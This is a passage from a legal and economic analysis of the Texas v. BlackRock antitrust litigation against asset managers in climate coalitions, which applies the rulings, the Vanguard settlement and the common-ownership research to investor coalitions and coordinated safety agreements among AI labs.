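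The managers' other defence was the investment safe harbour, which their lawyers had called bright-line protection for passive minority shareholders. At the hearing in June 2025 they conceded that an institutional investor could lose this protection through how it used its shares, but argued that "using" shares meant something drastic, such as demanding a board seat or threatening to buy more stock and install new directors. Kernodle disagreed, because the statute covers use "by voting or otherwise". In his view the allegations that supported the claimed violation also put the managers outside the safe harbour, so he did not need to decide whether they had bought the shares solely for investment.

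The managers warned that this would leave no institutional investor protected by the safe harbour, because all of them vote and meet with companies. Kernodle answered that an investor keeps its protection as long as it does not use its votes and meetings to lessen competition. He also distinguished the states' case from an attack on index funds as such. On his reading, a fund that merely owns several competitors does nothing unlawful, but he accepted that horizontal shareholding could violate Section 7 if the investor uses it to restrict competition. As far as he knew, no court had ruled on that question before.

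Kernodle relied on two related cases that federal enforcers had brought against financial investors. In the 1970s the Department of Justice sued a Cleveland bank that held 27% of one company and 14% of its competitor. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged a plan by two private equity firms to buy 22.6% of a company when they already owned half of its rival. In both cases the stakes were larger than an index manager typically holds, and fewer investors held them.

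### The evidence of an agreement

The states had a harder time showing an agreement, which Section 1 requires. They had no direct evidence, such as a recorded call or an employee's admission. They argued that joining the climate groups was direct evidence, but Kernodle rejected this because a firm that joins such a group makes a promise to the public, not necessarily to the other members. The states had also accepted that not every member was a conspirator.

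That part of the ruling helps coalitions, because membership alone did not count as direct proof of a conspiracy. Kernodle still let the claim proceed on circumstantial evidence, calling it "a close call".

Kernodle began with the managers' similar conduct. They had joined the same initiative within weeks of each other, made similar statements, and used votes or meetings towards similar ends. Similar conduct is not enough by itself, so a plaintiff also needs plus factors, which are circumstances that make independent action less likely, and Kernodle found three.

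The first was a shared moral motive. He inferred from their membership that the managers believed they had to fight climate change, and added that good intentions do not excuse a violation. The second was a shared economic motive. The managers had billions of dollars in companies that profited when coal prices soared, and each would have more influence if the others applied pressure too. The third was an alleged agreement to make the coal companies disclose their production plans.

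These factors are fairly weak evidence. Hundreds of investors had the same moral motive, and most were not in the alleged conspiracy. The third factor is an agreement that Kernodle inferred largely from the same memberships, votes and statements, so it adds little independent support. The economic motive is stronger, but any manager that holds an entire industry through index funds has it. If all three count, a plaintiff could find similar factors in almost any coalition of large shareholders that cares about its cause. An AI coalition's founding statement would be evidence of the moral motive.

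The managers raised several objections that an AI coalition would also raise. They compared the climate groups to trade associations, which courts do not automatically treat as conspiracies. Kernodle replied that the groups had asked their members for commitments and had aimed at a whole industry. In an older case the managers relied on, a trade association had only certified products that met its standard and left everyone free to buy others. The managers also said they had taken part to different degrees and not cast identical votes. Kernodle answered that conspirators need not contribute equally or act at the same time.

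They also pointed to their statements that they would act independently and follow their clients' wishes. Kernodle treated this as a factual dispute that he could not resolve so early in the case. This matters for a coalition whose handbook is full of disclaimers like those of Climate Action 100+. Such disclaimers may persuade a jury, but under this ruling they don't stop a lawsuit from reaching discovery, when each side must hand over its emails and minutes.

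Kernodle refused to apply the per se rule. Competitors who agree to restrict their own output fall under that rule, but the states alleged that investors had agreed to press competitors in a different industry. The managers called this "the first of its kind", and the states did not dispute that. Courts apply the per se rule only to restraints they know well, so he used the rule of reason. An investor coalition whose agreement included only its own members would therefore have a good argument for the rule of reason. The argument would weaken if the AI labs agreed with each other through the coalition.

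BlackRock called the suit "an absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders", according to S&P Global (2025). That description misses the claim Kernodle allowed, which concerns an agreement among the three shareholders. The economist Florian Ederer told S&P Global that the case would be easy to win if discovery turned up clear agreements between the managers and the coal companies. Otherwise the states would have to rely on indirect effects, which are hard to separate from everything else that happened to coal in those years.

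### When disclosure becomes the problem

The states' second claim under Section 1 concerns the exchange of information, which suggests that even asking companies for disclosure can carry antitrust risk. Competitors can keep prices high without a formal deal if each knows what the others plan to produce. A mining company that expects its rivals to limit output can limit its own without fear of losing customers to them. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and they are most suspicious when the information concerns current or future plans.

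Climate Action 100+ wanted mining companies to include planned thermal coal production in their climate targets and to disclose the emissions their customers would cause by burning the coal. The states argued that rivals could use the emissions figure to estimate a company's planned production. If a tonne of coal releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a company that forecasts 40 million tonnes of customer emissions reveals that it plans to sell about 20 million tonnes of coal. Kernodle found it plausible that the three managers had agreed to demand this information and that the demand threatened competition.

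The risk came from figures about future output in a market with few producers, and he did not suggest that all climate reporting is suspect. Investors would create little of this risk by asking the AI labs to publish safety test results, but much more by asking each lab how much computing power it planned to use for its next model and when it intended to release it.

### What fell in 2025 and what survived

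Apart from antitrust, five states accused BlackRock of deceiving customers. It had marketed four funds with a notice that they did not follow a "sustainable, impact or ESG investment strategy". The states said BlackRock had still used the votes from those funds' shares to pursue climate goals. Kernodle dismissed Louisiana's claim and two of Nebraska's because of exemptions in their statutes, but let claims under the laws of Texas, Montana, Iowa and Nebraska continue. Investors run this risk when they pledge all their assets to a coalition's aims but sell some funds to people who do not share those aims, and members of an AI coalition could make the same mistake.

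All the antitrust claims survived, including those under the laws of nine states. Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* wrongly lists the state antitrust claims as dismissed. Both sides agreed that these claims should stand or fall with the federal ones, and Judge Kernodle denied the motion to dismiss on all of them. The survival of the state claims became important in 2026, when the states' power to recover money for electricity customers came into dispute.

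### The federal agencies and Interstate Circuit

In May 2025, before the hearing, the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of the law in someone else's case. According to the Justice Department, it was the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on the antitrust implications of common shareholdings. The FTC's commissioners approved it 2–0, with one recused.

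Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, accused the managers of "climate change scaremongering", and the Justice Department tied the filing to the president's orders on energy. The agencies' legal position was more measured. They said that the safe harbour protects most index investing and most advocacy on corporate governance, but not managers who use shares in competitors to encourage a market-wide cut in output. Kernodle borrowed their example of normal behaviour, conferring with directors about "best practices for governance structures and oversight processes". The law firm Stinson, in *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules*, read the agencies' statement as their first explicit confirmation that investors can talk to companies about governance and still count as passive.

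For coalitions, the most worrying part was the agencies' use of a case about Texas cinemas, *Interstate Circuit v. United States*. In 1934 the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all of them. He asked them to make the cheaper cinemas, which showed films later, charge at least 25 cents in the evening and stop offering two main films for one ticket. The distributors largely went along. There was no evidence that they had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1939 because each had taken part knowing that the others had the same letter.

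According to Arnold & Porter's *Applicability of Antitrust Laws to ESG Initiatives* (2025), the agencies cited the case to argue that accepting an invitation to act together is enough to violate Section 1, even if the conspirators never communicate. On that view, a climate group's public pledge is the invitation and each manager accepts it by signing, so the states would not need to prove that BlackRock and Vanguard communicated with each other.

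The reasoning does not fully apply to asset managers. A distributor that obeyed the cinema chain alone would have lost business to the others, so it made sense to obey only if the rest did the same. An asset manager can have good reasons to join a climate group whatever its rivals do, for instance because a large pension client insists on it. Kernodle did not go as far as the agencies either. He cited *Interstate Circuit* for the narrower point that conspirators need not act simultaneously, and he held that joining a group was not direct evidence of a conspiracy.

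The cinema case fits the relationship between a coalition and the AI labs better than the relationship among investors, because the chain was a customer that wrote to competing suppliers. A coalition would be doing something very similar if it sent one letter to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asking all of them to delay a class of model. If all three then delayed, a plaintiff could argue that each had accepted the invitation because it knew the others had received it. Separate letters would weaken that argument, particularly if each asked for something that the lab would find worth doing even if the others did not.

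### Vanguard's settlement

Vanguard settled with all thirteen states on 25 February 2026, and the parties dismissed it from the case the next day. Vanguard denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million, about $2.3 million a state on average, and to accept five years of limits on how it oversees the companies in its US funds. The limits matter far more to a firm of Vanguard's size than the money. The terms below come from the Climate Litigation Database and from the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026).

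| What Vanguard accepted | Does it reach beyond climate? |
|---|---|
| It will engage with companies and vote solely to further fund investors' financial interests | Yes, on every subject |
| It will not press any company to reduce carbon emissions | No |
| It will leave the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) | Yes, because the PRI also works on social and governance topics, including AI |
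| It will stay out of organisations that advocate specific output or emissions targets, or that require climate commitments | Apparently, because output targets exist outside energy |
| It will not sell shares, or threaten to, in order to make a company act | Yes |
| It will not use its shares to direct a company's business strategy | Yes |
| It will not nominate directors or file shareholder proposals | Yes |
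| It will offer a choice of voting policy to investors in funds with at least half of its US equity fund assets | Yes |

Vanguard also agreed to give the states certain evidence, which may help them against BlackRock and State Street.

Most of these terms are not specific to coal. For five years Vanguard cannot file a proposal on AI safety at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, or threaten to sell its shares if a board refuses its requests. If the ban on output targets is as broad as it sounds, Vanguard would also have to stay out of any coalition that called for a specific cap on the training of new models. It can still ask directors how they oversee the risk of a catastrophe, and it can vote for another investor's proposal if its stewardship team concludes that the proposal would make money for the funds. But as more of Vanguard's clients choose their own voting policies, it will control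 fewer votes, and a coalition will find it harder to win a large block of votes at once.

The settlement binds no other manager and sets no precedent, but others may copy it because it shows what satisfies the states. It also shows that leaving a group does not end the legal risk. Vanguard had quit the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative almost two years before the suit, and the states argued, ThinkAdvisor reported, that formally withdrawing from Climate Action 100+ did not remove the threat from the managers' shareholdings. Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's attorney general, welcomed the deal partly because AI is increasing demand for energy, so at least one enforcer already sees AI's growth as a reason to restrain investors.

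### The order of November 2026

BlackRock and State Street chose to fight the case, and in March 2026 they tried to narrow it. Koenig (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Want GOP States' ESG Suit Pared*, reported their argument that people who buy electricity are too far removed from coal. A mine sells coal to a power company, which burns it and sells electricity to households, whose bills also cover power lines, gas, wind and taxes. Perera (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*, reported that by May the managers were saying the chain "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties".

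The argument draws on *Illinois Brick*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision. Under federal law, usually only the first buyer from the wrongdoer can recover damages for an overcharge. If a mine overcharges a power company by $10 million, the power company can recover damages even if it passed most of the cost on to its customers, who cannot. The rule spares courts from tracing an overcharge from one buyer to the next. Many states, including Iowa and Nebraska, let later buyers sue under state law.

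The states replied in April that only Iowa and Nebraska wanted damages on behalf of these indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). On 2 November 2026, Jarvis (2026) reported that the judge had narrowed the suit but let stand the claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought for their resident electricity consumers. The managers' motion had targeted claims that depend on electricity bills, so the judge probably cut other states' claims of that kind. The dispute was about who can recover money and for which losses. It did not reopen the question of whether the managers had plausibly conspired or misused their shares, and the case has yet to reach trial.

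Another court was stricter in September. Michigan had accused oil companies of conspiring for decades to hold back renewable energy and keep prices high, almost the reverse of the Texas theory. According to A&O Shearman's *Michigan Court Dismisses Energy Antitrust Suit For Lack Of Standing* (2026), a federal judge dismissed the case because too many other forces had shaped energy prices and because most Michigan residents were indirect buyers. Investors who pressed the AI labs could rely less on this defence, because many businesses buy access to models straight from the lab. If an unlawful agreement raised the price, those businesses would be direct buyers and could sue under federal law.

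The Texas suit may end for political reasons before anyone proves or disproves the conspiracy. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas, Iowa and Kansas in November 2026, and Koenig (2026) reported in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* that these results could doom the suit. If those three states withdrew, ten would remain, and only Nebraska would be suing on behalf of electricity customers. Other plaintiffs could still cite Kernodle's 2025 opinion, though it does not bind other judges.

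## The case that joint engagement is ordinary shareholder advocacy

Lawyers for BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard told the court that the firms' conduct as shareholders was "commonplace" for managers of index funds, according to Insurance Journal's *Top Fund Managers Ask Federal Court to Dismiss Climate-Related Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). Two trade bodies filed briefs in support: SIFMA, which represents American broker-dealers, banks and asset managers, and the Investment Company Institute, which represents funds that serve more than 126 million Americans. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University, which favours action on climate change, has made the fullest defence of the climate groups themselves.

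The two trade bodies addressed only the Section 7 claim, not the charge that the three managers had conspired. An investor coalition can use the trade bodies' arguments about voting, but to defend acting together it has to rely on the arguments of the managers and the Sabin Center.

### Joining a group and deciding alone

In June 2025 the managers' lawyers told the court that there was no evidence the firms had coordinated, and that taking part in the climate groups had not committed them to any policy, according to Claims Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*. They relied heavily on the voting record. BlackRock and State Street had opposed a few coal directors but never voted as a bloc, and shareholders re-elected those directors anyway. Vanguard had never voted against a coal company's management. Ken Buck, formerly the senior Republican on the House antitrust subcommittee,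 made the same points, according to Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock*.

The Sabin Center's *Guilt by (Climate) Association* (Hanawalt and Fitch, 2026) checks the documents that the states quoted. One of the strongest quotations, from the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, called for an immediate end to support for companies building new coal infrastructure. Judge Kernodle's opinion treated this in places as a requirement, but Hanawalt and Fitch found that it was one of five options from which members could choose. Another was to phase out coal investments with no set date, and a third was to stop financing only those coal power stations that do not capture their carbon. The states also said that Climate Action 100+ had metrics requiring less thermal coal. According to Hanawalt and Fitch, these were two of the eighteen factors in a system for scoring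 companies' strategies.

The enforcers reply that an agreement on an aim is still an agreement, even if each party chooses its own means. If ten farmers agree to grow less wheat and each decides which field to leave empty, they have still agreed to grow less wheat. But this reply works only if every option open to the managers leads to less coal, and some do not. Selling coal shares does not close a mine, because the shares pass to a new owner and the company can keep mining.

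The voting record is good evidence that the managers had not agreed to vote alike. It is weaker evidence against a looser understanding, since the states never claimed that the three had to cast identical votes. The directors' re-election bears on whether the pressure had any effect. Under the rule of reason, the states must prove harm as well as an agreement, so the managers could win if their campaign failed, even if they had an agreement.

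### Lower emissions and lower output

Hanawalt and Fitch argue that investors who ask for lower emissions are asking companies to limit a harmful by-product, not to sell less. An output restriction raises prices because customers get less of something they want to buy, and customers do not buy the carbon dioxide from a power station.

Their main authority is the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *California Dental Association v. FTC*. The association, to which about three quarters of California's dentists belonged, restricted how its members could advertise discounts and quality. The FTC treated the lost advertising as harm to competition. The Court replied that the relevant output was presumably dental services, and that a dentist who advertises less may treat as many patients as before.

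The decision helps the managers less than Hanawalt and Fitch suggest. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at whether the restrictions harmed competition among dentists, without clearing the association. Under the same reasoning, the court in the Texas case would examine whether limits on emissions led companies to sell less coal, which the two sides already dispute.

Whether the investors were asking mining companies to produce less coal depends on which emissions they meant. A company can capture the methane that leaks from its seams, or replace its diesel trucks, without mining less. But most of the emissions come from power stations burning the coal, and a mining company can do little about those except sell less. Climate Action 100+ wanted mining companies' targets to cover both kinds.

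Hanawalt and Fitch object that the states cited no authority for treating a cut in a coal company's emissions as a cut in production, and that the attorneys general of twelve of the thirteen states had recently praised President Trump's talk of "clean coal". That is embarrassing for the states but doesn't refute their argument, because by 2022 only one large American coal power station, Petra Nova near Houston, had captured carbon on a commercial scale, and it treated only part of its exhaust.

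The Sabin Center also responds that companies can use offsets. A net-zero pledge counts a company's emissions minus those it pays others to remove or avoid, so in principle a coal company could meet its pledge by buying offsets while mining more coal. Because it can buy them at any time, competitors can also learn little from the pledge about its production next year.

Covering customers' emissions with offsets would be expensive. Each tonne of coal produces about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so offsets at $5 a tonne would add about $10 to the cost of the coal, and coal from the Powder River Basin has often sold for less than $15. A producer that did this would have to raise its price steeply and would lose sales. The offset defence therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the managers did not promise a particular cut than to the claim that a coal company could have kept its pledge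 without one.

The federal agencies rejected this distinction. According to B2BLocal, they wrote that cutting carbon "is no more a defense to the conduct alleged here" than it would be for airlines that fixed prices and flew less. The comparison works only if the managers agreed on output, which they deny. An airline can also cut emissions without flying less, by burning cleaner fuel.

Asking an AI lab for safety work is closer to the dental case than to the coal case, because a lab can publish its test results and still sell the same model, just as a dentist can drop an advertisement and still treat the same patients.

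### Owners of the whole economy

The Investment Company Institute (2025) argued that the alleged scheme made no financial sense, because most asset managers and their clients hold shares in many more companies that use energy than produce it. If coal becomes more expensive, a few mining shares gain while factories, shops and data centres pay more for power. Hanawalt and Fitch similarly argue that a manager whose clients hold shares across the whole market cannot escape the damage from climate change by selling one company, so reducing that risk is a financial aim as much as a moral one.

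Both arguments weaken the states' claim that the managers wanted cartel profits, at least over the three years in question. But the climate argument also gives the managers a reason to want less coal. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of coal shares and $50 billion of everything else. If closing the mines made the coal shares worthless but prevented a 0.5% loss on the rest, the fund would lose $100 million and save $250 million. The fund would want the mines closed, even though no coal company would choose to close them. The enforcers worry about this difference between the owner's interest and the company's.

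They also reply that courts weigh only benefits to competition, so a saving for the owners of seaside hotels cannot offset what power companies overpay for coal. But they accept part of the managers' argument. According to Columbia Law School, the agencies' statement of interest allows an investor to press a company to leave one market for a more profitable one, even though that reduces output in the first market.

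Under this concession, the main question is whether the advice would make sense for the company if its rivals ignored it. An investor could tell Google to move its engineers from general models to drug discovery because drugs will earn more. The concession does not cover an investor that wants every lab to hold back because a catastrophe would hurt the rest of its portfolio, though that may be an excellent financial reason.

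### Small stakes and scattered producers

SIFMA stressed in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association* (2025) that none of the managers had controlled a coal company, nominated a director, taken a board seat or proposed a corporate action that needed shareholders' approval. BlackRock, the largest of the three holders, held between 4% and 16% of each company. The Investment Company Institute added that managers do not own the shares, which belong to funds and clients with different goals. One manager may run an index fund that holds coal companies, an active fund that bets on energy and a fund that holds no energy shares.

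The trade body also relied on a 2024 ruling about Welsh Carson, a private equity firm with a minority stake in a company that had bought up anaesthesia practices across Texas. The FTC argued that Welsh Carson broke Section 7 by keeping its shares. The judge dismissed the claim, noting that the FTC had cited no case holding a minority investor without control liable for what the company did, "however hands on" the investor had been.

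The enforcers answer that influence is enough, and Kernodle agreed, for the reasons he drew from the case over du Pont's stake in General Motors. The Welsh Carson ruling also differs because the FTC sought to hold an investor liable for harmful purchases made by its company, whereas the Texas complaint accuses the investors themselves of causing the harm. The point about ownership is weaker still, because the Clayton Act covers using shares to vote, and the manager usually votes them.

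Hanawalt and Fitch argue that because each manager's stake was too small to sway a coal company by itself, the states' Section 7 claim depends on the alleged conspiracy almost as much as their Section 1 claim does. If the states cannot prove an agreement, they will probably lose most of both claims.

Hanawalt and Fitch also question whether shared owners can raise prices in the coal market. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. By the states' own estimate, thermal coal scores 522, and the country has more than 600 active coal companies. The states reply that the score would be 2,116 if the companies in which the managers hold shares merged. That number is 46 squared, because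 those companies have 46% of the market. The states are treating companies in which the managers hold roughly a third of the shares as though the managers owned all of them.

The southern Powder River Basin is much more concentrated, with a score of 2,409. But only three of the nine listed companies mine there, and the climate groups never mentioned the basin in their commitments. The agreement the states allege is therefore clearest in the less concentrated market, where a cartel is least plausible.

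An AI coalition could not count on this defence, because a few companies develop the most capable models. A market shared equally by five labs would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

### Do shared shareholders raise prices?

Economists have tested whether companies compete less when the same investors own them, even if no investor asks them for anything. The best-known case that they do is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), a study of US airline fares from 2001 to 2014.

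"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" used a modified HHI that rises when rivals share owners. If two airlines split a route equally and have separate owners, the route scores 5,000. If the same investors own both airlines in equal parts, the score is 10,000, as though one airline flew the route. The paper compared changes in this score with changes in fares on each route. It also used BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009, which changed who held airline shares for reasons unrelated to any route. It estimated that shared ownership made fares on the average route 3% to 7% higher.

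Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), tracing the original result to market shares rather than ownership. The modified score depends on both, and market shares move with fares for many ordinary reasons. If a new convention centre fills one airline's planes, its market share and fares may both change without any action by its shareholders. Kennedy and colleagues (2017) built a fuller model of competition among airlines and also found no evidence that shared owners raised fares.

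Azar himself qualified the finding in a 2022 paper with Xavier Vives, which found that ownership by asset managers was associated with higher fares on some routes and lower fares on others. Combined ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares overall. This fits the argument that investors who own shares across the whole economy have less to gain from high fares because they also own the airlines' customers, though a correlation on airline routes cannot prove it.

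Studies of other industries mostly favour the managers. Azar and colleagues linked shared ownership to worse terms on bank accounts, but Federal Reserve economists Gramlich and Grundl found only muted effects in banking. Koch and colleagues (2021) found no robust link between shared ownership and profits or prices across many industries.

Breakfast cereal is a cleaner test, because a few companies make most of it and large investors hold shares in several of them. In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021), Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson used supermarket scanner data to compare two accounts of how the companies set prices, one in which each company maximises only its own profit and one in which it also gives weight to the profits its shareholders make from its rivals.

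Each account implies a different cost of making a box of cereal. Under a good account, that cost should not change with things unrelated to production, such as which products compete with the cereal. The account in which each company pursues its own profit fit better. The economists also estimated that the effect on prices would have been large if companies had considered their shareholders' other holdings, so the test could have found a serious problem, but it did not.

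The Investment Company Institute's brief cites a 2023 survey which concluded that the newest and most credible studies contain relatively little evidence of harm. The survey is useful, but Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, who wrote it, had each co-written one of the sceptical papers. The brief also selects evidence for one side. It quotes Judge Douglas Ginsburg as saying that for every study that finds harm, three refute it, which compares the number of studies but not their quality.

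On balance, the evidence does not show that index funds raise prices merely by holding competing companies. That undermines proposals to break up index funds but only partly answers Texas's claims, because most of this research is about investors who may never have asked the companies for anything. The states allege that the managers made requests and agreed to make them together, which an airline study can neither prove nor disprove.

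### Does pressure change what companies do?

There is some evidence that companies respond to large shareholders on climate. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal, 2021) found that the three managers concentrated their engagement on large, high-emitting companies in which they held significant stakes. Companies in which they held more shares tended to emit less afterwards, and this link grew stronger as the managers made public commitments on sustainability.

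The economists read this as consistent with effective engagement, but it is only an association, and the managers may have held more of the companies that were already changing. The economists also did not measure whether the companies sold less, which is the question that matters most to antitrust law.

In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li found that joint campaigns run through the PRI's network were effective in reaching their stated goals when a lead investor worked with a group of supporters. Climate Action 100+ uses the same structure. The goals in the study concerned environmental and social conduct, and a company can meet many of them with a new policy or better disclosure.

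Climate Action 100+'s count of net-zero pledges does not show how many of them the coalition caused, because its target companies were also under pressure from governments, lenders and campaigners. A better test would compare the companies at the bottom of the coalition's original target list with similar ones that just missed it, before and after the launch. It would also have to measure output, in tonnes of oil, coal or steel, because a company can make a pledge or set up a board committee without producing less.

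A coalition recruits members and raises money by claiming credit for what companies do, but in court it does better if it had little effect. A plaintiff would, for example, read Climate Action 100+'s case study on Exxon to a jury. The safest successes to claim are those that don't affect output, such as a board committee or a published test.

### Why coal output fell and prices rose

Coal was declining long before the managers joined any climate group. Its share of American electricity fell from nearly half in 2008 to about a fifth in 2022, as cheap gas, wind and solar replaced it. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group that campaigns against coal, attributed the decline to competition from cleaner energy. That competition explains why coal companies were shrinking, but not why the price of coal rose between 2019 and 2022, since falling demand should lower prices.

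The pandemic and the gas market can explain much of that. US coal output fell from about 706 million short tons in 2019 to 535 million in 2020, when offices and factories closed, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Gas prices roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022. Many power companies can switch between gas and coal, so they wanted more coal just after mines had laid off workers, while railways were short of crews to move it. Output recovered only to about 594 million tons. Mine owners who expected customers to close their plants within ten years had little reason to open new pits when high prices might last only two years.

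National coal output fell about 16% from 2019 to 2022, while output from the publicly traded thermal coal producers in the states' complaint fell 19.2%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the national total includes those companies and coal for steelmaking. Even so, the companies' decline looks fairly ordinary for the industry. SIFMA adds that in the states' own table, some public companies raised output and some private ones cut it.

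The Powder River Basin is harder for the managers to explain. Gas prices, the pandemic and railway problems affected every mine there, yet the private producers expanded while the listed ones contracted. Hanawalt and Fitch answer that listed companies are more exposed to regulatory scrutiny, disclosure rules, reputational damage and shareholder campaigns. Attributing the gap to shareholder campaigns is close to the states' theory. If that explanation is right, the dispute is over whether each shareholder campaigned alone.

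One lawful explanation is that Arch Resources, one of the basin's largest listed producers, decided in 2020 to run down its thermal mines and concentrate on coal for steelmaking. The FTC had just persuaded a court to block Arch's joint venture with Peabody, which would have combined their mines in the basin. If Arch changed course because steelmaking coal paid better, its cuts fall within the agencies' concession about moving to a more profitable market. The basin has so few listed companies that this decision alone could account for much of the difference.

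Discovery, which Columbia Law School says will continue through 2027, should narrow the possible explanations for the coal companies' output decisions. The most useful documents would be the companies' production plans from before and after each meeting with a manager. If a board approved an expansion, met BlackRock and State Street, and then cancelled it citing the managers' demands, the states would have the causal link they now lack. If the plans follow gas prices and customers' closure dates, the states' case on harm would look very weak.

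The managers' messages to each other matter more for the alleged agreement. A single email asking how a rival will vote may be innocent, but a series of them before each coal company's annual meeting would be hard to explain. Vanguard's settlement requires it to provide the states with witnesses as well as documents, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), and those witnesses could help either side.

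### Critics on the left

Some progressives distrust investor coalitions even when they share the coalitions' aims. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote in the Wall Street Journal in December 2022 that antitrust law does not let enforcers "turn a blind eye to an illegal deal" because the parties promise an unrelated social benefit. She was writing mainly about companies that make environmental promises to win approval for mergers. Two years later, according to the Climate Litigation Database, the Texas complaint used the same words against the asset managers.

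Progressive critics object to large asset managers having this power at all. Hanawalt and Fitch, who defend the climate groups, concede that alliances of the world's largest asset managers raise the prospect of unaccountable "private governance", in which firms make decisions that normally belong to elected governments. Voters cannot remove the head of BlackRock, and if three managers can press an industry to shrink, they can also press it to grow. They can also drop the subject when politicians threaten them, as several managers did in 2024.

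Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl (2017) proposed that an investor with shares in several competitors in a concentrated industry should hold no more than 1% of that industry, unless it is an index fund that commits to being purely passive. Under that rule BlackRock would have to choose between keeping its large holdings in AI developers and trying to influence how they manage catastrophic risk. SIFMA warns that if large managers stop voting, activist shareholders and proxy advisers gain influence.

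These critics have much less reason to object to a church pension fund filing a proposal that every shareholder can vote on. Their objection is strongest when a few managers that together hold a large share of several labs privately agree on how fast those labs should develop new models.

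## The case for official guidance or an exemption

Legal uncertainty can deter investors and labs from joint work that a court would have allowed. Several lawyers and AI executives therefore want officials to explain how they interpret the law or to change it. Their critics answer that the law already permits honest safety work. Nearly all of this debate is about agreements among labs, and it covers investors only by implication.

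### The request for a narrow waiver

The case for guidance or an exemption starts with the race between labs. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that labs under commercial pressure may cut corners on safety, that joint testing and shared information could reduce the danger, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial work of this kind. According to an analysis on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, a cautious company can be stopped merely by the perception that enforcers might act. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* said that no company can credibly slow down alone, because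 less careful rivals would overtake it.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned this into a proposal in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his plan. Each lab would first give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, which it can do without consulting a competitor. Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, which would eventually extend to other countries.

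The limits create the antitrust problem. Labs might agree, for example, that a model able to break into computer systems at a certain success rate must pass alignment tests (checks that it behaves as its developers intend) before anyone develops it further. They might also cap the computing power used in training, or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his plan within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

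OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three did not need a waiver to talk about it. This is some evidence against the claim that antitrust fears stop the labs from cooperating. But Lehane and Amodei may have had different conversations in mind. Labs run little legal risk when they warn each other about a dangerous flaw in their models, but if they discuss how slowly each of them should train its next model, a court could treat the conversation as evidence of an unlawful agreement, even if nobody signs anything.

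The request also became broader, or at least less clearly narrow. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

### What officials can and cannot promise

People in this debate often use "guidance", "safe harbour" and "exemption" interchangeably. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, warns against this because each gives a different degree of protection.

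| Protection | Who gives it | What it does | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or a policy statement | The Justice Department and the FTC | Explains when the agencies are unlikely to sue | States, private plaintiffs, and the agencies if they change their minds |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | The Justice Department or the FTC | States the agency's view of one described plan | The same |
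| Partial safe harbour in a statute | Congress | Lowers the risk, for instance by ruling out triple damages | Anyone, but for less money |
| Exemption in a statute | Congress | Makes the covered conduct lawful under antitrust law | Only plaintiffs who show that the conduct falls outside the exemption |

The Justice Department and the FTC therefore cannot by themselves grant the waiver that Amodei seems to want. They can decline to sue, but they cannot stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. A private lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI down, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

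### The withdrawn guidelines

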